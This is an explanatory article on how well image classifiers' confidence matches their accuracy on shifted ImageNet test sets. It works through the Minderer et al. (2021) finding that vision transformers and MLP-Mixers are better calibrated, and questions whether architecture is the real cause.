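# Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift: architecture family compared with model size and pretraining

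## Confidence, calibration and the shifted ImageNet test sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures and give each prediction a probability, called its confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right.

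Neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other. The usual test set for image classifiers is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images of each of 1,000 classes. A useless classifier that labelled every image "goldfish" with 0.1% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, because 0.1% of the images are goldfish.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but also overconfident, meaning that their average confidence exceeded their accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared newer models and reported that two architectures without convolution, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining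 fully explained this. Researchers still disagree about whether the architecture itself is the cause, since several later studies have found convolutional networks that are calibrated as well or better.

Calibration matters most under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in training. For example, a hospital where doctors review only low-confidence cases needs confidence to fall when a new scanner or a blurred image makes the classifier less accurate. If confidence stays high, the doctors won't review the wrong diagnoses.

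### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the raw score (or logit). Scores can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and a picture gets a score of 4 for "Persian cat", 2 for "lynx" and 1 for "candle". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The predicted class is "Persian cat" and the confidence is about 84%.

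This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a prediction made with 84% confidence has an 84% chance of being right, and training can even widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual loss function penalises a network for putting little probability on the correct class. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident.

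The exact condition for calibration, in the form that most studies use, concerns only the predicted class, and its name is top-label calibration. Write $Y$ for the true class of a random picture, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The classifier is calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A stricter condition requires the probabilities of all the classes to be calibrated together, including the 11% for "lynx", which top-label calibration ignores. In both conditions, the probability on the left is an average over some population of pictures, so a network is calibrated only for a given kind of picture. A network with fixed weights can meet either condition on clean photographs and fail it badly on foggy ones.

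### Expected calibration error

No finite test set allows an exact check of that condition, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two pictures share the same value. The standard workaround is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

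Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Within that bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of predictions that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Take ten predictions and three bins of equal width:

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
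|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.20, 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.82, 0.88, 0.92, 0.98 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.11, so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. Overall, though, the classifier is right on 6 of the 10 pictures and its average confidence is 0.61, a gap of only one point. The ECE is larger because the formula takes the absolute gap in each bin, so underconfidence in the lowest bin cannot cancel overconfidence in the highest. With all ten predictions in a single bin, the same classifier would get an ECE of 0.01. Published studies use many more bins (Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, Minderer and colleagues 100 with equal numbers of pictures), and the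 choice can affect which model appears better calibrated, partly through a statistical bias in the estimate.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with average confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The toy classifier gives three points. The point at (0.25, 0.50) is well above the diagonal because those predictions were right more often than their confidence implied. The point at (0.50, 0.50) is on the line, and the point at (0.90, 0.75) is below it, which indicates overconfidence. (*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) swaps the meanings of the two sides, evidently by mistake.) The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few images. The ECE formula accounts for this by weighting each gap by its share of the predictions.

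### Temperature scaling

Much of the miscalibration in neural networks is overconfidence, which has a simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides all the raw scores by one constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "Persian cat" drops from 84% to 63%. With $T = 0.5$, they become 8, 4 and 2, and the confidence rises to 98%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores.

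Researchers choose $T$ using labelled images held out from training. They pick the value that minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to an image's true class. The fit takes a fraction of a second. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce ECE from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer DenseNet and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common calibration method.

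Temperature scaling has two limits that matter when comparing models. First, its single constant moves all confidences in the same direction, so it corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence but leaves the rest of the miscalibration in place. It would do little for the toy classifier above, whose low-confidence predictions need more confidence and whose high-confidence predictions need less. This is why Minderer and colleagues report their results both before and after temperature scaling. Second, the method relies on the held-out pictures resembling the test pictures. A temperature that suits ordinary photographs may be quite wrong for drawings.

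### ImageNet and its shifted versions

ImageNet comes in two sizes, and papers are often unclear about which one they use. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, while the competition subset, usually called just ImageNet, has 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures in 1,000 classes (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The organisers never released the labels of the official test set, so researchers report results on the validation set. This set is the in-distribution test because its pictures came from the same process as the training pictures. Five other test sets keep the ImageNet classes but alter the pictures in different ways.

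ImageNet-C keeps the photographs and damages them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation pictures and applied 15 artificial corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

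Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The severity scale is the test set's most useful feature for calibration research, because researchers can follow the same photographs as the damage increases and see whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one spare corruption for each group, and some later work, such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), counts all 19 corruptions.

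ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift and the hardest to describe. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 new pictures from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, with the best going from 83% to 72%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attribute the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The size of the drop is open to question, because a later re-analysis, cited by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, corrected for statistical biases in how the set was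 built and found a drop of only 3.6%.

ImageNet-R tests a change in style, using 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to collect only photographs, so a classifier trained only on ImageNet has seen few renditions. A standard 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

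ImageNet-Sketch is a narrower test of the same kind. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the search to black and white, and removed bad results by hand. They kept 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, adding flipped or rotated copies where they had too few. The pictures lack the colour and most of the texture that a classifier might rely on. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection that is evidently ImageNet-Sketch, so the two test sets overlap and good results on both are not independent. Minderer and colleagues used the other four shifted sets but not ImageNet-Sketch.

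ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that are hard for one network. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of pictures for 200 classes and deleted every one that a 50-layer ResNet classified correctly, or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then picked 7,500 clear pictures by hand from the rest. They estimate that people classify about 90% of these correctly. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used in the selection, classifies about 2% correctly.

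At 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, almost any confidence is too high, so a model's ECE is close to its average confidence and measures little else. The set also consists of images that a convolutional network misclassified. Other convolutional networks may share that network's weaknesses more than transformers do, which would bias a comparison of architectures. This is a reason to give ImageNet-A less weight than the other sets when judging the effect of convolution.

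For both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, researchers usually discard the scores of the 800 absent classes before computing the softmax, so the confidence is a probability among 200 classes.

### How the networks process an image

An image network has to combine information across different places in the picture and across the features it has computed at each place. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes the main designs by how they do each.

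A convolutional network processes an image with small filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a patch of, say, 3 by 3 positions, then moves one step at a time across the image, using the same weights everywhere. Each layer has many filters, one for each feature. Because a single layer combines only neighbouring positions, the network can combine information from opposite corners only after many layers. Most convolutional networks also reduce the resolution in later layers and add more features to compensate. The design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

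The vision transformer (ViT) makes much weaker assumptions about space than a convolutional network. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and treat them like the words of a sentence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another learned vector that encodes its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the self-attention step, the network calculates from the contents of the patches how much each should contribute to every other one, and updates each vector with the corresponding weighted mix, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. In the second step, a small fully connected network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each vector separately. The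 network must learn from data most of what convolution assumes about space. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained only on ImageNet, without strong regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million pictures, the gap closed or reversed.

MLP-Mixer splits an image into patches, as ViT does, but doesn't use attention. It arranges the data in a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. One MLP processes each column, mixing information between patches, and another processes each row, mixing the features of a single patch. The weights that mix the patches are fixed after training, whereas in a transformer they depend on the image. Tolstikhin and colleagues remark that their model is, in the extreme case, "a very special CNN" (convolutional neural network), with one kind of filter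 as large as the whole image and another the size of a single patch. The line between convolutional and non-convolutional networks is therefore less sharp than the names suggest. Neither ViT nor Mixer restricts each layer to a small neighbourhood.

Four other model families come up often in the literature on calibration. BiT (Big Transfer) is a convolutional ResNet with a different method of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and it comes in versions of very different size. ResNeXt-WSL is a convolutional relative of the ResNet, distinguished by its training data. Swin, from 2021, is a transformer that reintroduces some convolutional assumptions. It computes attention only inside small windows, shifts the windows from one layer to the next, and reduces the resolution in stages. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ResNet modified with many transformer-era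 choices, including larger filters and a modern training recipe, but it has no attention. Swin and ConvNeXt are useful for the argument about architecture because they separate features that go together in ViT and BiT.

Model names encode their size. ViT-L/16 is the Large transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and smaller patches require more computation. BiT-R101x3 is a 101-layer ResNet with layers three times as wide as usual.

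### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of these models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to classify a very large collection of images with its own set of labels. In fine-tuning, the developers replace the last layer with one that has an output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and continue training on ImageNet, often at a higher resolution. In ViT, the new layer starts with all its weights at zero, so every class gets the same score and the confidence is 0.1% on every image. The finished classifier's confidence develops during fine-tuning, and the details of that stage can affect calibration considerably.

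The number of pretraining images ranges from 1.3 million to about a billion among these models. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) presents three versions: BiT-S with 1.3 million images (ImageNet itself), BiT-M with 14 million (ImageNet-21K) and BiT-L with 300 million from JFT, a private Google collection. ViT and Mixer used the same three sources. ResNeXt-WSL was pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with their hashtags as labels. WSL stands for weakly supervised learning, so called because hashtags are much less reliable labels than human annotations.

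Pretraining also makes distribution shift harder to define, because the shifted test sets differ from ImageNet but not necessarily from everything a model has trained on. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues point out that the Instagram images used to pretrain ResNeXt-WSL include many drawings and other renditions. ImageNet-R therefore partly resembles that model's training data, and good results on it are weaker evidence of robustness than the same results from a model trained on ImageNet alone.

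### Comparing models on two measures at once

Often no single model is best on both accuracy and calibration. Suppose model A is 85% accurate with an ECE of 3%, model B is 80% accurate with an ECE of 1%, and model C is 82% accurate with an ECE of 4%. A beats C on both measures, so these figures give no reason to choose C, even though C is more accurate than B. The choice between A and B depends on what the user needs. A and B are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other model in the comparison is both more accurate and better calibrated.

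The label depends on which models are in the comparison. If a model D with 86% accuracy and an ECE of 2% is added, A loses the label but B keeps it. Whole families can be compared in the same way, because a family's models, from small to large, usually trace a curve of accuracy against ECE. If one family's curve has the lower ECE at every accuracy, changing the size of a model in the other family will not close the gap.

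## The 2021 study that ranked model families by calibration

Before 2021, the most thorough evidence on calibration under distribution shift came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and it was discouraging. They kept the network fixed and varied the method used to produce confidence estimates. For ImageNet, they evaluated a 50-layer ResNet on test images altered by 16 types of corruption, each at five severities.

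The baseline was ordinary softmax confidence, and the alternatives included temperature scaling. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten copies of the network, each with different random starting weights. Dropout switched off random units during prediction and averaged the results of 128 passes. Two methods that needed less computation added randomness only in the last layer. The table gives the spread of ECE over the corrupted sets.

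| Method | A quarter of sets had an ECE below | Median ECE | A quarter of sets had an ECE above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Temperature scaling helped, but it still left an ECE above 12.9% on a quarter of the sets. The ranking of the methods also depended on how poor calibration became. Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on the sets where calibration stayed good, but had about twice the ensemble's ECE on the sets where it didn't.

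Ovadia and colleagues concluded that calibration consistently worsens as shift increases, whatever the method, and that better calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. Their clearest example used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Variational inference, which learns a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate method on the ordinary digits, but it gave the best probabilities by a wide margin once the digits were rotated or moved far enough.

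All of their ImageNet results came from a single design, the 50-layer ResNet, so their conclusion about all methods could not be extended to all networks. On CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten classes), they doubled the number of filters in a smaller ResNet, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift.

### Models, test sets and measurements

Minderer and colleagues instead varied the network and used no special method for estimating uncertainty apart from temperature scaling. They posted the study in June 2021, revised it in October and published it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

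The main figures compare seven model families. Four of them are ViT, MLP-Mixer, BiT and ResNeXt-WSL. SimCLR is a ResNet that learned from images without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture. CLIP learned to match images with the text that accompanied them, and it classifies ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, without any training on ImageNet labels. AlexNet, the oldest, was the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition. An eighth family, the convolutional EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, appears only in the supplement. The eight families have 28 variants between them:

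| Family | Design | Variants | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | No convolution, no attention | 4 | 60 to 590 | JFT, 300 million images (2.5 billion for one variant) |
| ViT | Transformer | 5 | 87 to 633 | Probably JFT, 300 million images |
| BiT | Convolutional | 5 | 26 to 937 | JFT, 300 million images |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | 4 | 88 to 829 | Instagram images with hashtags |
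| SimCLR | Convolutional | 3 | 26 to 384 | Images without labels |
| CLIP | One ResNet, one transformer | 2 | 26 to 88 | Images with text |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | 4 | 8 to 67 | ImageNet, plus JFT without its labels |
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 1 | 62 | None beyond ImageNet |

The ViTs were very likely pretrained on JFT, but this is an inference, because Minderer and colleagues name the pretraining data of each Mixer variant but not of the ViTs. They report error rates of 19.4% for the smallest ViT (B/32) and 11.8% for the largest (H/14), or accuracies of 80.6% and 88.2%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured 80.7% and 88.0% for the same two models after pretraining on JFT, and 81.3% and 85.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The H/14 accuracy that Minderer and colleagues report is close to the JFT result and about three points above the ImageNet-21K result.

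This matters for the comparison. If the inference is right, ViT, BiT and all but one of the Mixer variants had the same 300 million images to learn from, and pretraining volume can't explain the differences between those three families in the first place. (They did not go through the images the same number of times, however.)

Minderer and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on a random 20% of the validation images (10,000) and calculated every result on the other 40,000. For ImageNet-C, they also excluded the corrupted copies of those 10,000 images. They fitted CLIP's temperature the same way, so it depended on ImageNet labels even though CLIP was not trained on them.

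They fitted the temperature on ordinary images only and then applied it to the shifted sets. This is realistic, because people who use a classifier rarely have labelled examples of a shift before it happens. The ECE reported "after temperature scaling" on the shifted sets therefore still includes any overconfidence that the shift adds, since the scaling removes only the average overconfidence on ordinary images.

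The 2021 study computes ECE with 100 equal-sized bins, each holding 400 images for the ordinary ImageNet images, 300 for ImageNet-R, 100 for ImageNet-V2 and 75 for ImageNet-A, so the estimates are noisier on the smaller sets. The study also repeats the main comparisons with other binning schemes and metrics, and reports that the same families tended to be better calibrated.

In addition to the 28 variants in the supplement, they released measurements for 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets, with 28 versions of the metrics. The test sets are evidently the 75 versions of ImageNet-C plus the ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The software, Google Research's *Robustness Metrics* library, is also public. It can test any model that outputs raw scores, and it allows different preprocessing for each model.

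Outsiders cannot retrain the models that used JFT because the dataset is private. Minderer and three co-authors had also co-written the ViT paper, the Mixer paper or both.

### Results on ordinary ImageNet images

Before temperature scaling, Mixer, ViT and BiT combined high accuracy with low ECE. All three did better than AlexNet and than the DenseNet and ResNet that Guo and colleagues had measured in 2017. Minderer and colleagues took this as evidence that the trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated had not continued. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy. But the results for Mixer, ViT and BiT overlapped, and BiT is a ResNet, so these results alone would not have supported any claim about convolution.

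The ranking appeared after temperature scaling. At a given accuracy, ViT and Mixer had the lowest ECE, followed by BiT. SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL had higher ECE than BiT, although all three are convolutional. Minderer and colleagues consider the scaled figures a better guide than the unscaled ones to what they call a family's intrinsic calibration, because average overconfidence or underconfidence can hide differences between families.

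Temperature scaling also resolved an apparent conflict with the older results. BiT and the 152-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues are both ResNets, yet BiT looked much better calibrated before scaling. After scaling, their ECEs were almost the same, 1.86% for the older ResNet and 1.85% for the smallest BiT, so the older network's miscalibration had been mostly overconfidence.

The remaining gaps between families are small. Minderer and colleagues give ECEs of 1.0% for the smallest ViT and 1.7% for the largest, but don't specify whether these are scaled. A large BiT (101 layers, triple width) had a scaled ECE of 2.4%. On ordinary images, the transformers' advantage is about one percentage point of average error in confidence. That could matter in an application that depends on fine differences in confidence, but few users would notice it. Because the gap is so small, it also matters how they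 measured ECE, since biases in the estimate can be of similar size.

### Results on shifted images

On ImageNet-C, error and ECE both rose with the severity of the corruption in nearly every case, as Ovadia and colleagues had found earlier. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was an exception before temperature scaling because it started out underconfident. The new finding was that ECE rose more slowly for ViT and Mixer than for the other families.

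Minderer and colleagues fitted a curve of ECE against error for each family. Where corruption raises the error to 50%, the scaled ECE is about 5% for ViT and Mixer and about 9% for BiT and ResNeXt-WSL. This gap is much larger than on ordinary images, and it matters more to anyone who relies on low confidence as a warning. But SimCLR, which is a ResNet, also has a scaled ECE of about 5% at that error. The advantage of ViT and Mixer under corruption is therefore clearest against BiT and ResNeXt-WSL, and I doubt that it extends to convolutional networks in general.

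The ranking of families largely held on the other shifted sets, which have no severity scale. The families that were Pareto-optimal on ordinary images remained so on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The amount of miscalibration changed far more than the order. After temperature scaling, most models had an ECE of roughly 1% to 5% on ordinary images, 5% to 7% on ImageNet-V2, 5% to 20% on ImageNet-R and 10% to 40% on ImageNet-A. The agreement on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence than the rest, because the way its images were selected may put BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL at a disadvantage.

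The stable ranking seems to contradict the conclusion of Ovadia and colleagues that calibration on in-distribution images does not carry over to shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues present it as a correction, noting that the earlier result might suggest little correlation between the two, but that they found the opposite across architectures.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues compared corrections applied to one network. A correction such as temperature scaling can fix the confidence on ordinary images without changing how the network responds to fog. Minderer and colleagues compared networks that differ throughout, and those differences are more likely to persist when the images change. Someone choosing between trained models can reasonably start with the one that is better calibrated on ordinary images, but calibration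 methods for a single model should still be tested on shifted data.

### From the ranking to architecture

The argument that architecture explains the ranking has four steps. The evidence behind them varies in strength:

1. Families lie on different curves of accuracy against ECE. Minderer and colleagues measured this directly. At any given accuracy in the range they tested, a ViT is better calibrated than a BiT.
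2. Changing a model's size does not move it onto another family's curve. This too is a measurement. Within most families the larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, so a change of size moved a model along its family's curve. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, improving on both counts as it grew, and they left that unexplained.
3. Changing the pretraining volume does not move it either. They measured this for BiT only, using 1.3 million, about 13 million and 300 million images. BiT stayed between SimCLR on one side and ViT and Mixer on the other.
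4. Architecture is therefore a major determinant of calibration. This is an inference from the other three steps, and no experiment tests it.

Minderer and colleagues are cautious about attributing calibration to architecture. In the abstract, they describe the results as "suggesting that architecture is a major determinant of calibration properties", and in the introduction they write only that the results "hint" at this. They also propose that what matters is the lack of convolution and its built-in assumptions about space, because the two best-calibrated families are the two without convolution, but they explicitly call this speculation.

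The evidence that size doesn't explain the gap between the families is fairly strong. The BiT models range from 26 to 937 million parameters, which more than covers the range of the ViTs, so it is hard to argue that BiT would have joined the ViT curve at an untested size. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of size (ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 but needs more computation and is more powerful), but the gap does not depend on which measure is used.

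The study varied the amount of pretraining data only for BiT, so its evidence on pretraining volume is more limited than its general wording suggests. It remains open how ViT and Mixer would have fared with less data. There is some reason to expect a difference, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers overfit more than ResNets of similar computational cost when the pretraining set is small, and overfitting is one way networks become overconfident. ViT-L/16 was 76.5% accurate on ImageNet after pretraining on ImageNet alone and 87.1% after pretraining on JFT. The study's ranking might therefore not hold for models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images instead of JFT's 300 million.

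The bigger gap is in the last step of the argument. Ruling out model size and pretraining volume leaves architecture as the explanation only if the families have no other differences, but they have many.

### Differences that came along with the architecture

Minderer and colleagues took most of their models as they found them, from the groups that had developed them. This is what made a comparison of such breadth affordable, and it let them judge the models that people actually use. It also means that each family came with its own training recipe, and that several things changed together whenever the architecture did:

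- The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. ViT and Mixer used one called Adam in pretraining. The BiT models in the comparison used stochastic gradient descent (SGD).
- The length of pretraining. The ViTs went through JFT 7 or 14 times, and BiT about 30 times. Minderer and colleagues did check this for BiT, where longer pretraining moved a model along the BiT curve and not off it, so it probably isn't the explanation.
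- Fine-tuning. ViT and Mixer had nearly the same procedure, with SGD, the same batch size, the same kind of schedule and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). BiT had its own.
- The kind of supervision. ResNeXt-WSL learned from hashtags, SimCLR from unlabelled images and CLIP from text, whereas ViT, Mixer and BiT learned from the JFT labels.
- The parts of the network other than convolution. ViT and Mixer both keep the same resolution through all their layers and use the same type of normalisation. BiT lowers the resolution in stages and normalises differently.

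Of these, the similarity between the ViT and Mixer training recipes poses the most difficulty for the argument. Although the two families process space in quite different ways, they share an optimiser, a fine-tuning procedure and, in most cases, a pretraining set, so they are not two independent examples of good calibration without convolution. If something in that recipe improved calibration, both families would show it, and the result would look like an effect of architecture.

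The smallest SimCLR and BiT models are both 50-layer ResNets of standard width, with 25.6 and 25.5 million parameters respectively. They differ in normalisation, but the most obvious difference is that BiT learned from labels and SimCLR without them. In the scaled results on ordinary images, BiT had the better combination of accuracy and calibration. This difference between two families with nearly the same architecture is evidence that training alone can produce a gap like the one between BiT and ViT. Minderer and colleagues connect the poorer calibration of SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL with learning from no labels or from noisy ones.

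After temperature scaling, the ResNets of Guo and colleagues, which used a 2017 training recipe and no JFT pretraining, were about as well calibrated as BiT. If recipes mattered a great deal among networks that learn from good labels, one would expect a larger difference. This is a point in favour of architecture, although it rests on two older models and on ECEs that Guo and colleagues calculated with 15 bins instead of 100.

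Existing models allowed a better-controlled comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when they compared how much compute training took. They warned that the schedule, optimiser and weight decay could affect the result as well as the architecture, so they trained ResNets, ViTs and hybrids (a ResNet whose output feeds a transformer) on JFT with the same optimiser and weight decay. One ResNet, 200 layers deep and three times the usual width, reached 87.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and ViT-L/16 reached 87.1%, both after 14 passes through JFT.

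The models in that pair were trained on the same data with the same optimiser, have nearly the same accuracy, and differ mainly in design. Comparing their calibration would have come close to a direct test. But Minderer and colleagues list only the BiT models from the original BiT paper, and no hybrids. CLIP offered another such pair, a ResNet version and a transformer version with the same kind of training, but the main text treats CLIP as a single family and doesn't compare the two.

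The table of 28 variants also lacks Swin and ConvNeXt, which would have helped to separate the effect of convolution from the other differences between model families. Swin came out in 2021 and ConvNeXt in 2022, after Minderer and colleagues had finished. Apart from the EfficientNets in the supplement, every convolutional model they tested was AlexNet or a form of ResNet. Their result is therefore strong evidence that ViT and Mixer were better calibrated than the ResNets of the time, but much weaker evidence about convolutional networks in general.

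## Whether convolution is what separates the families

Minderer and colleagues gave two possible reasons why networks without convolution might be better calibrated. ViT and MLP-Mixer make weaker assumptions about spatial structure, and earlier researchers had found that self-attention helps with some kinds of robustness. They left both explanations open and called for more work on whether their result generalises. They wrote that if it did, it might "further hasten the end of the convolutional era in computer vision".

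The two explanations lead to different predictions, because the main designs combine the relevant features in different ways:

| Design | Self-attention | Each layer combines only nearby positions | Resolution falls in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | No | No |
| MLP-Mixer | No | No | No |
| Swin | Yes | Yes, within windows | Yes |
| ConvNeXt | No | Yes | Yes |
| BiT | No | Yes | Yes |

If self-attention is the cause, Swin should be about as well calibrated as ViT, and ConvNeXt should be worse than both. If weak spatial assumptions are the cause, ViT and Mixer should do best, and Swin should be closer to ConvNeXt and BiT. Of the families in the 2021 comparison, only Mixer could help distinguish the two explanations.

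### The evidence from MLP-Mixer

Mixer has no attention and no ordinary convolution, and in 2021 it was about as well calibrated as ViT. A network evidently doesn't need attention to be well calibrated, which counts against the first explanation, at least in its simple form. The second explanation predicts Mixer's result, but the result also supports any explanation based on something else that ViT and Mixer share, such as their normalisation or most of their training recipe.

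The evidence also comes from only four Mixer models, all pretrained on very large datasets. Tolstikhin and colleagues found that Mixer overfits when trained on less data. It needed extra regularisation to reach 84.15% accuracy with ImageNet-21K pretraining, and a Mixer-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone reached 76.4%. The good calibration of the 2021 Mixers may therefore not carry over to Mixers with less pretraining.

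No later study appears to have measured the calibration of Mixer-type networks on shifted images. The closest is *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which evaluated 523 classifiers from two public collections on ordinary ImageNet images. Nine of them were ResMLPs, a design similar to Mixer. Among the five ResMLPs with ordinary training, the more accurate models were always better calibrated (a rank correlation of 1.00). Among the four that had learned partly from another network's outputs, the correlation was only 0.20. These correlations describe the trend within the family, so they cannot show whether ResMLPs are better or worse calibrated than convolutional networks. The survey did find that a subset of ViTs was better calibrated than every other architecture, including ResMLP.

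Mucsányi and colleagues cite an extensive analysis in which several Mixers, ViTs and BiTs were among the most accurate and best-calibrated models. BiTs are convolutional, unlike Mixers and ViTs.

The survey by Galil and colleagues is more informative about attention. The best ViTs stood out from convolutional networks and from many similar transformers, and neither Swin nor several other attention-based designs matched them. So attention is not sufficient for the best calibration on ordinary images, and Mixer suggests that it isn't necessary either. The families listed in the survey do not include ConvNeXt, so the case against convolution again rests on older convolutional designs.

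### Thirteen models with the same pretraining data

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared transformers with modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which had not been available for earlier studies. They also criticised the comparisons in two of those studies. One had compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The other had tried to be fair by using the same training recipe for both, which meant cutting the transformer's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropping some of its augmentation. The transformer then performed far below its usual level.

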